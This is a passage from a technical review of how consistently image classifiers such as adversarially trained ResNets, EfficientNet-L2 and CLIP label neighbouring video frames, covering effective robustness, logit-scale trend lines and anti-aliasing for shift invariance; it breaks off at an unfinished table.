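So a model can beat the trend and still be the worse classifier. The two definitions combine into

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))].

The first bracket is what the intervention gains in robustness. The second is what it gains or loses by changing the model's original accuracy. If an intervention greatly lowers that accuracy, the second bracket is large and negative, and even a real gain in robustness can't make up for it.

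### Adversarially trained models beat the trend but lose accuracy

Most of the 86 interventions leave a model close to the trend on the consistency shifts. Taori and colleagues name only two exceptions, adversarially trained models and the very large network EfficientNet-L2. They do not include anti-aliased networks, although these were designed to be less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

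On average, adversarially trained models lie 6.7 points above the trend on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust. But their average relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues report for versions of ResNet-50, is −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 points on YTBB-Robust.

These averages cover different sets of models. For ResNet-50 alone, the appendix gives an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust. These figures are fairer to compare with −8.5 and −0.7.

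The larger average of 6.7 is also hard to reconcile with the list of models. Thirteen of the 16 models in the adversarial group are ResNet-50s. If they average 4.3 points, the other three would have to average about 17 for the group to average 6.7. One of those three appears to be the ResNeXt-101 in the table above, which is only about 4.5 points above the rough line. The 6.7 figure probably comes from a different selection of models, so the true gain for a typical network may be nearer to four points than seven.

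If an ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the trend, the formula implies that adversarial training lowers its worst-frame accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by about 13 points through lower general accuracy and raises it by about four through greater robustness. The rough line puts an ordinary ResNet-50 almost three points above the trend, in which case the loss is nearer to 10 points and the gain from robustness is between one and two. A loss of this size is plausible because an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 44% to 70% for those in the adversarial group.

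On YTBB-Robust, adversarial training barely reduces accuracy on average, apparently because the networks lose less accuracy on the YouTube anchors than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s score 6.4 points higher on these anchors than the trend predicts.

The average of −0.7 is also too small to be clear evidence of a loss. The two ordinary ResNet-50s that Shankar and colleagues tested on YTBB-Robust differ by 0.9 points in pm-10 accuracy, so the choice of baseline alone could change the sign. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the pm-10 accuracies of two ordinary ResNet-50s from different studies differ by 2.6 points, which is far too little to cancel a loss of 8.5. The YTBB-Robust figures are also less reliable because they predate the correction to that benchmark's code.

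### Is the gain over the trend real?

This measure might make any network with reduced accuracy look robust. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 is about as accurate on the anchors as AlexNet or a small VGG network, so the trend compares a modern design with much older ones. If modern designs were steadier across frames at every level of accuracy, any method that lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy would appear to make it robust.

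The network trained on altered contrast is also a ResNet-50, and its original accuracy is even lower, but it lies almost exactly on the rough line. This is evidence against the suspicion that low accuracy alone makes a network look robust, though it is weak evidence because it comes from one network.

In a larger experiment of this kind with different photographs, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet images, which lowered their accuracy by varying amounts. The networks stayed on the trend for ImageNetV2, the set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. The paper doesn't report how the networks did on the worst video frames.

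Adversarial training doesn't help with every kind of shift. On ImageNetV2, nearly all the models in the adversarial group are within half a point of the trend, and the largest listed gain is 1.35 points. A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, which is similar to what the consistency shift tests. ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs with no particular relation to earlier ones, so there is no earlier answer to keep.

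With AdvProp, developers can train on adversarial images without losing accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, a small model, classifies 77.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly with AdvProp and 76.9% without it. But Taori and colleagues don't mention the AdvProp models among the outliers on video. If training on adversarial images were enough to make a model steadier, these models should have been steadier too. They may have been trained on too few such images, or the gain may depend on giving up some accuracy. The published results don't show which.

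Two ResNet-18s trained on the worst of ten rotations, a method that resembles the worst-frame loss, reached 69.1% and 68.6% on ImageNet, compared with 69.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Training on the worst example therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy much, which supports the idea that mislabelled or badly blurred video frames caused much of the harm from the worst-frame loss. However, the rotation-trained networks don't stand out on video either.

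### Noisy Student and the models with more data

EfficientNet-L2 is the only model in the testbed that combines high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on the worst frames. It lies 2.4 points above the trend on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points above it on YTBB-Robust. It is also the most accurate of the 204 models on ImageNet, at 88.3%.

Its developers trained it with a method called Noisy Student. A teacher network learns from labelled ImageNet photographs and then labels 300 million unlabelled images from JFT-300M. A student network learns from both collections, while the training procedure distorts the images and randomly switches off parts of the network. The student then becomes the teacher, and the cycle repeats.

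In one step, which resembles stability training, the teacher labels a clean image and the student has to give the same label to a distorted version of it. This could make a network's predictions steadier without lowering its accuracy. Taori and colleagues suggest studying the effect of self-training, the general name for learning from a network's own labels.

But one model isn't enough to tell which part of the recipe matters, because EfficientNet-L2 is also much larger than most of the others and was trained on many more images. Its gain on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is about as large as the uncertainty in a single accuracy on that benchmark. The gain on YTBB-Robust is much larger than the uncertainty, but it needs confirming with the corrected code.

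The other models with more training data don't do both. This is surprising, because Taori and colleagues conclude that most techniques bring no robustness to natural shifts, and that larger and more diverse training sets are the main exception. Their conclusion fits the results for new photographs. ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram images are 1.3 to 1.6 points above the trend on ImageNetV2, though a ResNet-101 trained on the 300 million JFT images is slightly below it.

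Adversarial training has the clearest effect on flicker, and extra data has little effect except in EfficientNet-L2. Taori and colleagues write that adversarially trained models generally have effective robustness on video but usually little or no relative robustness. In these results, existing methods rarely improve worst-frame accuracy, but adversarial training does make networks steadier than others of similar accuracy. A reader who saw only the abstract would miss this and conclude that existing methods do nothing about flicker.

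### A second comparison with 39 models

Google researchers published a similar study, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), in the same month. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues tested 39 models on 23 measures of robustness, including ordinary accuracy and pm-10 accuracy on both video benchmarks. The models included three Noisy Student networks, several with AdvProp, and the video-trained network of Tschannen and colleagues. They describe pm-10 accuracy as requiring a model to classify the anchor and all the frames around it correctly.

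The different tests rank the models similarly, as measured by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pm-10 accuracy is 0.89 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.84 on YTBB-Robust. Ordinary accuracy and pm-10 accuracy on the same videos agree even more closely, at 0.97 and 0.96. Ranking models by their accuracy on single frames therefore mostly shows which ones do best on their worst frames.

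Djolonga and colleagues also checked whether the tests could distinguish model families. They trained a simple classifier to guess a model's family from its ImageNet accuracy, then added other scores as inputs. Most helped little, but those from video and from other sets of new images helped most, so video tests contain some information that ImageNet accuracy lacks.

Their most useful experiment varied the amount of data and the length of training separately, which the ready-made models in the larger testbed don't allow. They trained a ResNet-101 three times the usual width on one million to 13 million images from the full ImageNet collection, then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 classes. The table shows how much the error rate fell compared with the network that had one million images and the shortest training. A negative number means that errors increased.

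| Test | 1 million images, 10 times the training | 13 million images, shortest training | 13 million images, 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ordinary accuracy | 1.7% | 25.9% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, pm-10 accuracy | −1.9% | 18.5% | 26.6% |
| YTBB-Robust, ordinary accuracy | −3.0% | 14.3% | 16.8% |
| YTBB-Robust, pm-10 accuracy | −2.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% |

Longer training on a million images did not help. Training on 13 million images cut worst-frame errors considerably, and longer training on the larger set cut them further. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network under the best of these conditions cut worst-frame errors by another 18.8% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10.2% on YTBB-Robust. Gains were smaller throughout on the YouTube footage in YTBB-Robust, possibly because part of the error there comes from the mismatch between the classes, which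 more photographs can't fix.

Djolonga and colleagues conclude that increasing the size of a model and its training set makes it more robust. This helps users, because the model gets more of the worst frames right, but it doesn't mean that the model flickers less than its accuracy predicts. On the rough trend line for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a network that makes 36.6% fewer errors on ordinary frames should make about 30% fewer on the worst frames. The measured reduction was 26.6%. The extra data seems to have helped by making the network more accurate, with no sign of an additional gain in steadiness. The two studies therefore agree when accuracy on the worst frames is distinguished from steadiness relative to ordinary accuracy.

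### What reviewers objected to

The conference that accepted the larger study, NeurIPS 2020, published the peer reviews of the paper. Three of the objections affect the video results.

One reviewer found the logit-scale line cumbersome and saw no proof that it was the best way to control for accuracy. The choice of line does matter for accurate models. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the accuracy of Shankar and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-152 falls from 84.8% to 70.2%. This is 0.4 points above an ordinary straight line through AlexNet and NASNet-Large, but about 2 points below the logit line through the same two networks. That difference is as large as EfficientNet-L2's gain on the same benchmark. Another reviewer agreed that the concern was valid but thought the line fitted nearly all the tests well enough.

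The same sceptical reviewer pointed out that the paper gives no method for choosing the baseline for relative robustness. For an altered ResNet-50, the obvious choice is an ordinary ResNet-50, although different copies vary by a point or more. A new network design may have no version without the intervention.

A third objection was that the study ignored methods such as transfer learning, in which a model learns from some data of the new kind. For video, this means fine-tuning on labelled frames. Taori and colleagues left it out to see how models cope with data they haven't been prepared for, since developers can't always record suitable footage beforehand. Their finding that most interventions stay on the trend therefore doesn't cover training on video.

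### Limits of the comparison

Effective robustness depends on the baseline β, which predicts the same accuracy under the shift for all standard models with the same original accuracy. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that for other shifts the baseline may depend on other properties, such as the network's design. On video, individual networks scatter around the trend by several points, so an average over a family of models is more informative than any single value.

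Small test sets make this worse, and averaging over more models doesn't fully remove the problem because all of them are tested on the same videos. The large effects, including the 8.5-point loss for adversarially trained ResNet-50s, are bigger than this uncertainty, but differences of a point or two between interventions are not.

The testbed also reflects what was available in mid-2020. Its models are all convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and they all assign each image to a class from a fixed list. The testbed includes no transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, and no models that learn from images paired with text.

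In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) extended the collection with newer models of both kinds. They called a model robust if it was at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. Among more than 200 models, only three passed on natural shifts, and all three were trained on at least hundreds of millions of image–text pairs. EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student kept about 81% of its accuracy. Their table averages results across the natural shifts, so it doesn't show how any of these models did on the worst frame of a video.

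## Classifiers pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images

CLIP, which had never trained on labelled video or ImageNet labels, had the smallest accuracy drop of the classifiers tested by Shankar and colleagues. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the model.

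CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training made the two lists similar when the image and text belonged together. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's list with the lists for captions such as "a photo of a dog", one per class, and picks the class whose caption has the most similar list. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

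### CLIP's scores on the two benchmarks

Shankar and colleagues tested the largest version, ViT-L/14, a transformer that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The table compares it with the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the best of the models they tested that were trained on public data.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop in points | Share of original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
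| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 | 6% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 17% |
| YTBB-Robust | CLIP, zero-shot | 95.2% | 88.5% | 6.7 | 7% |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 | 9% |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, CLIP gets the anchor frame right but a neighbouring frame wrong in about 68 of the 1,109 videos, compared with about 162 for ResNet-152. If errors come in runs, as in the earlier calculation, CLIP would start a new run about once in every ten seconds of correct predictions at 30 frames per second, and ResNet-152 about once in every 3.5 seconds.

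Radford and colleagues report the same four accuracies for zero-shot CLIP, to the decimal, so the two papers probably share one measurement.

CLIP also does far better on video than expected from its accuracy on ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet-101 is about as accurate as CLIP on those photographs, but on ImageNet-Vid-Robust it classifies 71.5% of the anchors and 53.7% of the worst frames correctly. Radford and colleagues describe this gain as robustness, but their summary figures average the original and pm-10 accuracies, so they don't measure flicker separately.

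Shankar and colleagues call CLIP significantly more robust than the other models they tested. They also note that few researchers could afford to train such a model, and leave further study of its robustness to others.

### More consistent, or only more accurate?

For a model that is right on 95% of the anchors, a small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. CLIP's error rate on ImageNet-Vid-Robust more than doubles, from 4.7% to 10.8%, while the fine-tuned ResNet-152's slightly less than doubles, from 15.2% to 29.8%.

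The logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)), allows a fairer comparison of the two models. On this scale, CLIP's original accuracy is 3.01 and its pm-10 accuracy is 2.11, a gap of 0.90. For the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the gap is 1.72 − 0.86 = 0.86. For both models, the odds of classifying every frame in the similarity set correctly are a little over 40% of the odds of classifying the anchor correctly.

The rough logit line through AlexNet and NASNet-Large gives a similar result. At an original accuracy of 95.3%, it predicts a pm-10 accuracy of about 90%, close to CLIP's 89.2%. Two networks are too few for a reliable fit, but the appendix by Shankar and colleagues lists results for 32 standard networks on this benchmark, which allows a proper one.

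Let x be a network's original accuracy on the logit scale and y its pm-10 accuracy on the same scale. ResNet-50, for example, has x = ln(0.675/0.325) = 0.73 and y = ln(0.525/0.475) = 0.10. Over all 32 networks, the mean of x is 0.760 and the mean of y is 0.010. The least-squares line then has

slope = Σ(x − 0.760)(y − 0.010) / Σ(x − 0.760)² = 3.07 / 3.12 ≈ 0.983,

intercept = 0.010 − 0.983 × 0.760 ≈ −0.737.

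For CLIP, y = 0.983 × 3.010 − 0.737 ≈ 2.22, which converts back to 90.2%. CLIP's score is one point lower, well within its uncertainty (87.2% to 91.0%), so by this test CLIP has no effective robustness.

The prediction extrapolates far beyond the 32 networks, whose original accuracies range from 49.4% to 77.6%, or −0.02 to 1.24 on the logit scale. CLIP is at 3.01. Given the networks' scatter around the line, the prediction at that point could be anywhere from about 89% to 91.5%, and even this range assumes that the line stays straight where there are no standard networks to check it.

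The choice of scale matters a great deal here. A straight line through the unconverted accuracies of AlexNet and NASNet-Large predicts 81.0% for CLIP, which would put CLIP eight points above the trend. That line can't be right near 100%, but the logit line could also be wrong between 78% and 95%. Scores from Shankar and colleagues and from Radford and colleagues for a few models with accuracies in between help to decide between the two lines.

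| Model (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | Original accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Logit gap | Logit line predicts | Ordinary line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 0.86 | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| FixResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram images | 85.8% | 72.2% | 0.84 | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 88.0% | 82.1% | 0.47 | 77.2% | 73.2% |
| CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 77.2% | 0.88 | 79.1% | 74.4% |
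| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3% | 89.2% | 0.90 | 90.2% | 81.0% |

Apart from EfficientNet-L2, every model is one or two points below the logit line and between 0.4 and 8.2 points above the ordinary one. Only the ordinary line fits less well as accuracy rises. The logit gap varies only from 0.84 to 0.90, although these four models differ in design, training data and type of supervision. CLIP's small drop therefore probably comes from its high accuracy.

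EfficientNet-L2 is again the exception. It classifies fewer anchor frames correctly than either version of CLIP, but its pm-10 accuracy is almost five points above the trend line. Taori and colleagues put it only 2.4 points above their own trend line, so about half of that margin depends on the choice of line.

CLIP is still the better choice for an engineer who needs correct labels on every frame, because its worst-frame accuracy is 19 points higher than that of the fine-tuned ResNet-152. The logit analysis is relevant to a separate question, whether training on hundreds of millions of captioned images makes a network keep the same prediction when an image changes slightly.

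### The YouTube line doesn't hold at high accuracy

The same fit for YTBB-Robust uses 43 standard networks and gives a slope of 1.144 and an intercept of −0.675. It predicts a pm-10 accuracy of about 94% for CLIP, which scored 88.5%. Taken at face value, this gap of more than five points would mean that CLIP is less steady across nearby frames than the fit predicts.

But the line also predicts 90.6% for the fine-tuned ResNet-152, which scored 84.7%, an error of almost the same size. The line itself is probably inaccurate. The most accurate of the 43 networks gets only 65.2% of the YouTube anchors right, so the line has to be extrapolated even further than on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The poor match between ImageNet and YouTube classes also distorts the line, because a network with no suitable class for an object tends to be wrong on every frame, which lowers its original accuracy without adding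 to the drop.

The eight networks that Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned on YouTube frames are a better comparison, because they learned the YouTube classes directly and got 80.6% to 92.9% of the anchors right. Their logit gaps range from 0.83 to 1.03, with a median of 0.85. With the median gap, CLIP's pm-10 accuracy would be 89.4%, and with gaps across the full range it would be 87.7% to 89.6%. Its actual accuracy, 88.5%, is within that range. So on both benchmarks, CLIP behaves like an ordinary classifier with very high accuracy.

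### How much the class names contribute

Zero-shot CLIP has an advantage over the ImageNet networks because its captions name the benchmark's own classes, so its answers don't have to be mapped from ImageNet classes. Radford and colleagues give the example of the YouTube class "person". ImageNet has no general class for people, so an ImageNet network gets credit only for answering baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver.

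Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP without this advantage, by keeping its image network fixed and training a linear classifier, a single final layer, on the ImageNet photographs. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on video. Accuracy on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors was 89.1%, six points below zero-shot CLIP, and accuracy on the YouTube anchors fell from 95.2% to 68.7%.

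Both versions use the same image network, so the loss must come from the last layer or the classes, and it seems to come mostly from the classes. Radford and colleagues report that adapting CLIP to ImageNet made no significant difference on either video set. This can be true only if they compared the new layer with captions for the ImageNet classes, grouped in the same way. The large gains appeared when they switched to captions that used the video classes' own names.

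The version with the ImageNet classifier also shows that a small drop can be misleading. Its accuracy on YTBB-Robust falls 5.6 points, from 68.7% to 63.1%, which is less than zero-shot CLIP's 6.7-point drop. Its accuracy is also about 7.5 points above the line through the standard networks, so the model looks very robust.

A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the ImageNet classes make every model that uses them wrong on the same 28% of the YouTube videos. On the other 72%, this version of CLIP would get 95.4% of the anchors and 87.6% of the worst frames right, almost the same as zero-shot CLIP. The 28% was chosen to make the anchor accuracies match, but this doesn't guarantee that the worst-frame accuracies match too.

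EfficientNet-L2's large margin on YTBB-Robust may have a similar cause. Under the same assumption, its scores there rise from 67.7% and 63.5% to 94.0% and 88.2%, and its logit gap becomes 0.74, not far below those of the fine-tuned networks. Its margin on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is better evidence that the model is actually steadier across frames, because the class mismatch is much smaller there. The YTBB-Robust scores for models that use ImageNet classes also predate the August 2021 correction to the benchmark's code.

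Some of CLIP's accuracy could in principle come from test images that were also in its training data. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for copies of images from 35 evaluation datasets. They found a median overlap of 2.2%, and removing the copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They say they can't check how many copies the search missed among the 400 million training images. They also say that they repeatedly consulted full validation sets while developing CLIP, even though its evaluation is called "zero-shot".

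### Fine-tuned versions of CLIP

Developers often fine-tune a zero-shot model to improve it on one task, and this tends to make it worse on images of other kinds. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) propose a remedy called WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They fine-tune the model as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − α) · (zero-shot weights) + α · (fine-tuned weights).

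Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The averaged model is no slower to run than either. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores.

Wortsman and colleagues tested on both video benchmarks, fine-tuning only the last layer. They almost certainly fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs, since their fine-tuned scores are close to those Radford and colleagues got by doing so.

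| Version of CLIP | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors only | YTBB-Robust, anchors only |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 96.5% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, averaging with α = 0.5 improves on the fine-tuned model by 9.0 and 23.2 points, but the averaged model is still slightly worse than the zero-shot model on the first benchmark and six points worse on the second. The best α beats zero-shot CLIP by 0.6 and 0.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. WiSE-FT is useful mainly to someone who also wants high accuracy on ImageNet photographs, where the averaged model scores 83.7% and the zero-shot model scores 76.6%.

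These figures don't measure flicker. Wortsman and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as shifts caused by changes over time in videos, but they report only original accuracy (pm-0), which leaves out the neighbouring frames. Averaging two models that make different mistakes could plausibly make the answers steadier across frames too, and computing pm-10 accuracy would be an easy way to test this.

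### New pictures and slightly changed pictures

Results on still images may explain why CLIP is so accurate on video without being especially steady. Feuer and colleagues found that the advantage of models trained on images and text disappears on artificially altered images. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and similar renditions, a CLIP model gets 87.7% right, compared with 74.7% for EfficientNet-L2 trained with Noisy Student. On ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as noise and blur, CLIP gets 61.0% right and EfficientNet-L2 gets 83.9%.

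Feuer and colleagues point out that the altered images are copies of pictures a model has already classified, while the new kinds of picture are not. Neighbouring video frames are like the altered copies, since each is a slightly changed version of the anchor. Recognising many kinds of picture would help CLIP classify the anchors, while ignoring small changes would matter for the drop in accuracy between frames.

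EfficientNet-L2's training included distorted images, and Feuer and colleagues suggest that a CLIP-like model trained with similar distortions might gain the same ability. Radford and colleagues suspect that a lack of training on rescaled images hurts CLIP on low-resolution pictures.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) measures flicker in CLIP more directly, though on simulated video. It uses Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-P test and reports how often predictions change relative to AlexNet, whose rate is set to 100. CLIP's ResNet-50 version scores 113.7, so its predictions change more often than AlexNet's. The larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-50x4 versions score 98.9 and 90.1. The paper concludes that CLIP is less robust than standard models on this test.

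That result agrees with the view that training on captioned web images doesn't make predictions steadier, but it can't be applied directly to the video benchmarks. ImageNet-P uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and counts any change in the predicted class, including a switch between two dog breeds or from one wrong answer to another. These CLIP models are also much less accurate than the large transformer, with about 60% on ImageNet for the ResNet-50 version, and a model that is often unsure will often change its prediction.

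### Networks trained on video, and newer models

Training on video instead of captioned images hasn't produced a clearly steadier network either. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the video-trained ResNet-50 of Tschannen and colleagues is 2.5 points above the fitted logit line, compared with 3.0 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Shankar and colleagues downloaded.

CLIP's scores date from 2021. Whether anyone has since run the two benchmarks on the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 still needs to be checked, so CLIP's results shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. Many of the newer models answer questions about an image in free text, which makes them harder to test fairly. A model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same frame, so a tester would have to turn off the randomness or measure it separately. The tester would also have to match the answers to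 the benchmark's classes.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust may also be too small to rank very accurate models. If a newer model got 98% of the anchors right and stayed on the fitted line, its pm-10 accuracy would be about 95.6%. The drop would come from about 27 of the 1,109 videos, so a few wrong labels or badly matched frames could reverse the ranking of two models.

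## Tests with controlled image changes, and what causes the inconsistency

Several things change at once between two video frames. With a still photograph, a researcher can shift the image by one pixel, change nothing else, and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

### Moving a photograph by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six ready-made networks. They made pairs of almost identical pictures in four ways.

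- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to the network's input size, then do the same with the square moved one pixel diagonally.
- Black border: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it somewhere on a black background, then move it by one pixel.
- Filled border: do the same, but fill the background with colours averaged from the photograph's own pixels.
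- Rescaling: leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels a side.

Azulay and Weiss judged that a person can't see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs. They counted how often the network's highest-scoring class changed from one image to the other. The table shows results for trained networks that come with two software packages, PyTorch and Keras.

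| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black border, PyTorch | Black border, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8% | not listed | 19% | not listed |

These rates are high given that Azulay and Weiss applied the same one-pixel shift to every image, rather than choosing shifts to cause errors. In the black-border test, the PyTorch ResNet-50's score for its original top class moved by 8.6 percentage points on average, so the answers weren't just switching between two nearly tied classes.

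The count includes switches between narrow classes, so the rates would be lower with the broad classes of the video benchmarks. The two copies of ResNet-50 differ by more than a factor of two on the crop test, so training seems to matter as well as network design.

### Why the standard design allows it

A convolutional layer applies a small filter at every position of the picture and produces a grid of responses. If the picture shifts by one pixel, so do the responses. Many networks end by averaging the responses over all positions, and the average doesn't depend on where the responses are. A network built only from these steps would give the same answer after any shift, apart from effects at the picture's edges.

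Real networks also discard responses to save computation. At several points they keep only every second value in each direction, which is called subsampling. The values they keep depend on where the object falls on the grid.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the effect with a row of eight values that wraps round at the ends. Max pooling takes the larger of each pair of neighbouring values and keeps every second result. The last three rows of the table add a blur before the other results are discarded. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

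| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Larger of each neighbouring pair | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blur the pairwise maxima instead | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5 |
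| Keep every second blurred value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without the blur, moving the input by one step doubles the average that the network passes on. With it, the average stays the same.

Under the sampling theorem, a classical result in signal processing, samples represent a signal faithfully only if they are taken at least twice as often as the signal's fastest variation repeats. A pattern that varies too fast for the sampling rate shows up in the samples as a different, slower pattern, an effect called aliasing. This is why spinning wheels can seem to turn backwards on film. Blurring before sampling prevents aliasing by removing the fast variation.

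Azulay and Weiss prove that if a layer's responses meet the theorem's condition, their average over the retained positions doesn't change when the picture moves. The proof extends to pictures whose parts move by different amounts, as long as everything that affects a given response moves together. This matters for video, where an animal turning its head moves only part of the picture.

If a network's responses don't satisfy the sampling theorem, its design guarantees the same answer only for shifts that are exact multiples of its subsampling factor. In Inception-ResNet-V2, that factor is 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 qualifies. Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the responses of each network's intermediate layers. After a one-pixel shift, classifiers that used early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

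### Why training doesn't make up for it

Training could in principle teach a network to give the same answer when an object moves within the image, even though the network's design doesn't guarantee it. Developers train on random crops, so the network gets each photograph in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that a network trained this way keeps its answer only for pictures similar to its training photographs, and that those photographs are very similar to one another. In almost every ImageNet photograph of a Tibetan terrier, for instance, the dog's face is close up and in the centre.

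In one test, researchers varied the size of the photograph within its border. When the photograph nearly filled the picture, as training photographs do, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. When it was about 100 pixels in size, the same change altered the newer networks' answers about 30% of the time.

Another test measured how closely each picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. All the pictures came from the crop procedure, so none had an artificial border. The rate of changed answers was close to zero for the pictures most like their neighbours and approached 30% for those least like them.

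Unusual pictures may also be harder to classify, which probably explains part of the result but not all of it. A network that gives two classes similar scores may switch between them after any small change, whether or not it has learned to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in a picture predicts how often other networks change their answers, but less well than the picture's resemblance to training photographs does.

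The typicality curves were similar for all three networks in the test, which Azulay and Weiss attribute to the networks being trained on the same photographs. ImageNet contains few of the off-centre, distant or half-hidden animals that are common in video. It is therefore more plausible that classifiers in the fixed-frame test by Shankar and colleagues failed on the same video frames partly because they shared a weakness, and not only because those frames were harder.

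Training on more varied images makes classifiers more consistent, but mostly on the kinds of variation they were trained on. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, using shrunken and shifted pictures for one and enlarged and cropped pictures for the other. Each became more consistent mainly on the kind of picture it had trained on.

### Are more accurate networks less sensitive to shifts?

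Azulay and Weiss concluded in the 2018 version of their paper that modern networks are less stable under shifts than older ones. Gu and colleagues found the opposite with their 24 models. The more accurate models tended to have higher conditional accuracy after a small shift.

Gu and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Azulay and Weiss to the test images. Azulay and Weiss had placed a shrunken photograph inside a larger image, which is unlike anything in training. Gu and colleagues moved the cropping window across the original photograph, which leaves no empty space to fill. They also point out that, in Azulay and Weiss's results, the networks became more consistent as the photograph approached its normal size.

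In Zhang's tests on ordinary photographs, more accurate networks also tended to be more consistent, which supports Gu and colleagues. Zhang took two differently shifted crops of each ImageNet picture and measured consistency as how often a network gave both crops the same class. AlexNet had 56.6% accuracy and 78.2% consistency, while ResNet-101 had 77.4% accuracy and 89.8% consistency. Across the nine unmodified networks Zhang lists, accuracy and consistency correlate at 0.97, or at 0.83 without AlexNet, which is far from the others on both measures.

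Accurate networks are more consistent on normally framed photographs, but high accuracy doesn't prevent inconsistent predictions on unusual ones. The typicality test in the later version of Azulay and Weiss's paper supports the second point without artificial borders, and Gu and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to it.

Gu and colleagues found another sign of subsampling's effect. Their models' predictions were about as steady after a 16-pixel shift as after a one-pixel shift, which the researchers attribute to random cropping in training. The predictions were steadier after shifts of exactly 4 or 8 pixels, which keep the picture aligned with the grids of the first few subsampling steps. By the same reasoning, they should have been at least as steady after a 16-pixel shift as after an 8-pixel one. They may not have been because a larger shift replaces more of the picture's edge, but the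 study doesn't test this.

### Blurring before discarding

Zhang's remedy, shown in the example, is to compute the maximum at every position, blur the result, and then discard values. The same change works for other layers that subsample. Zhang made this change to several standard networks and retrained them on ImageNet. The table gives results for the widest blur, which spans five values.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Consistency under shifts |
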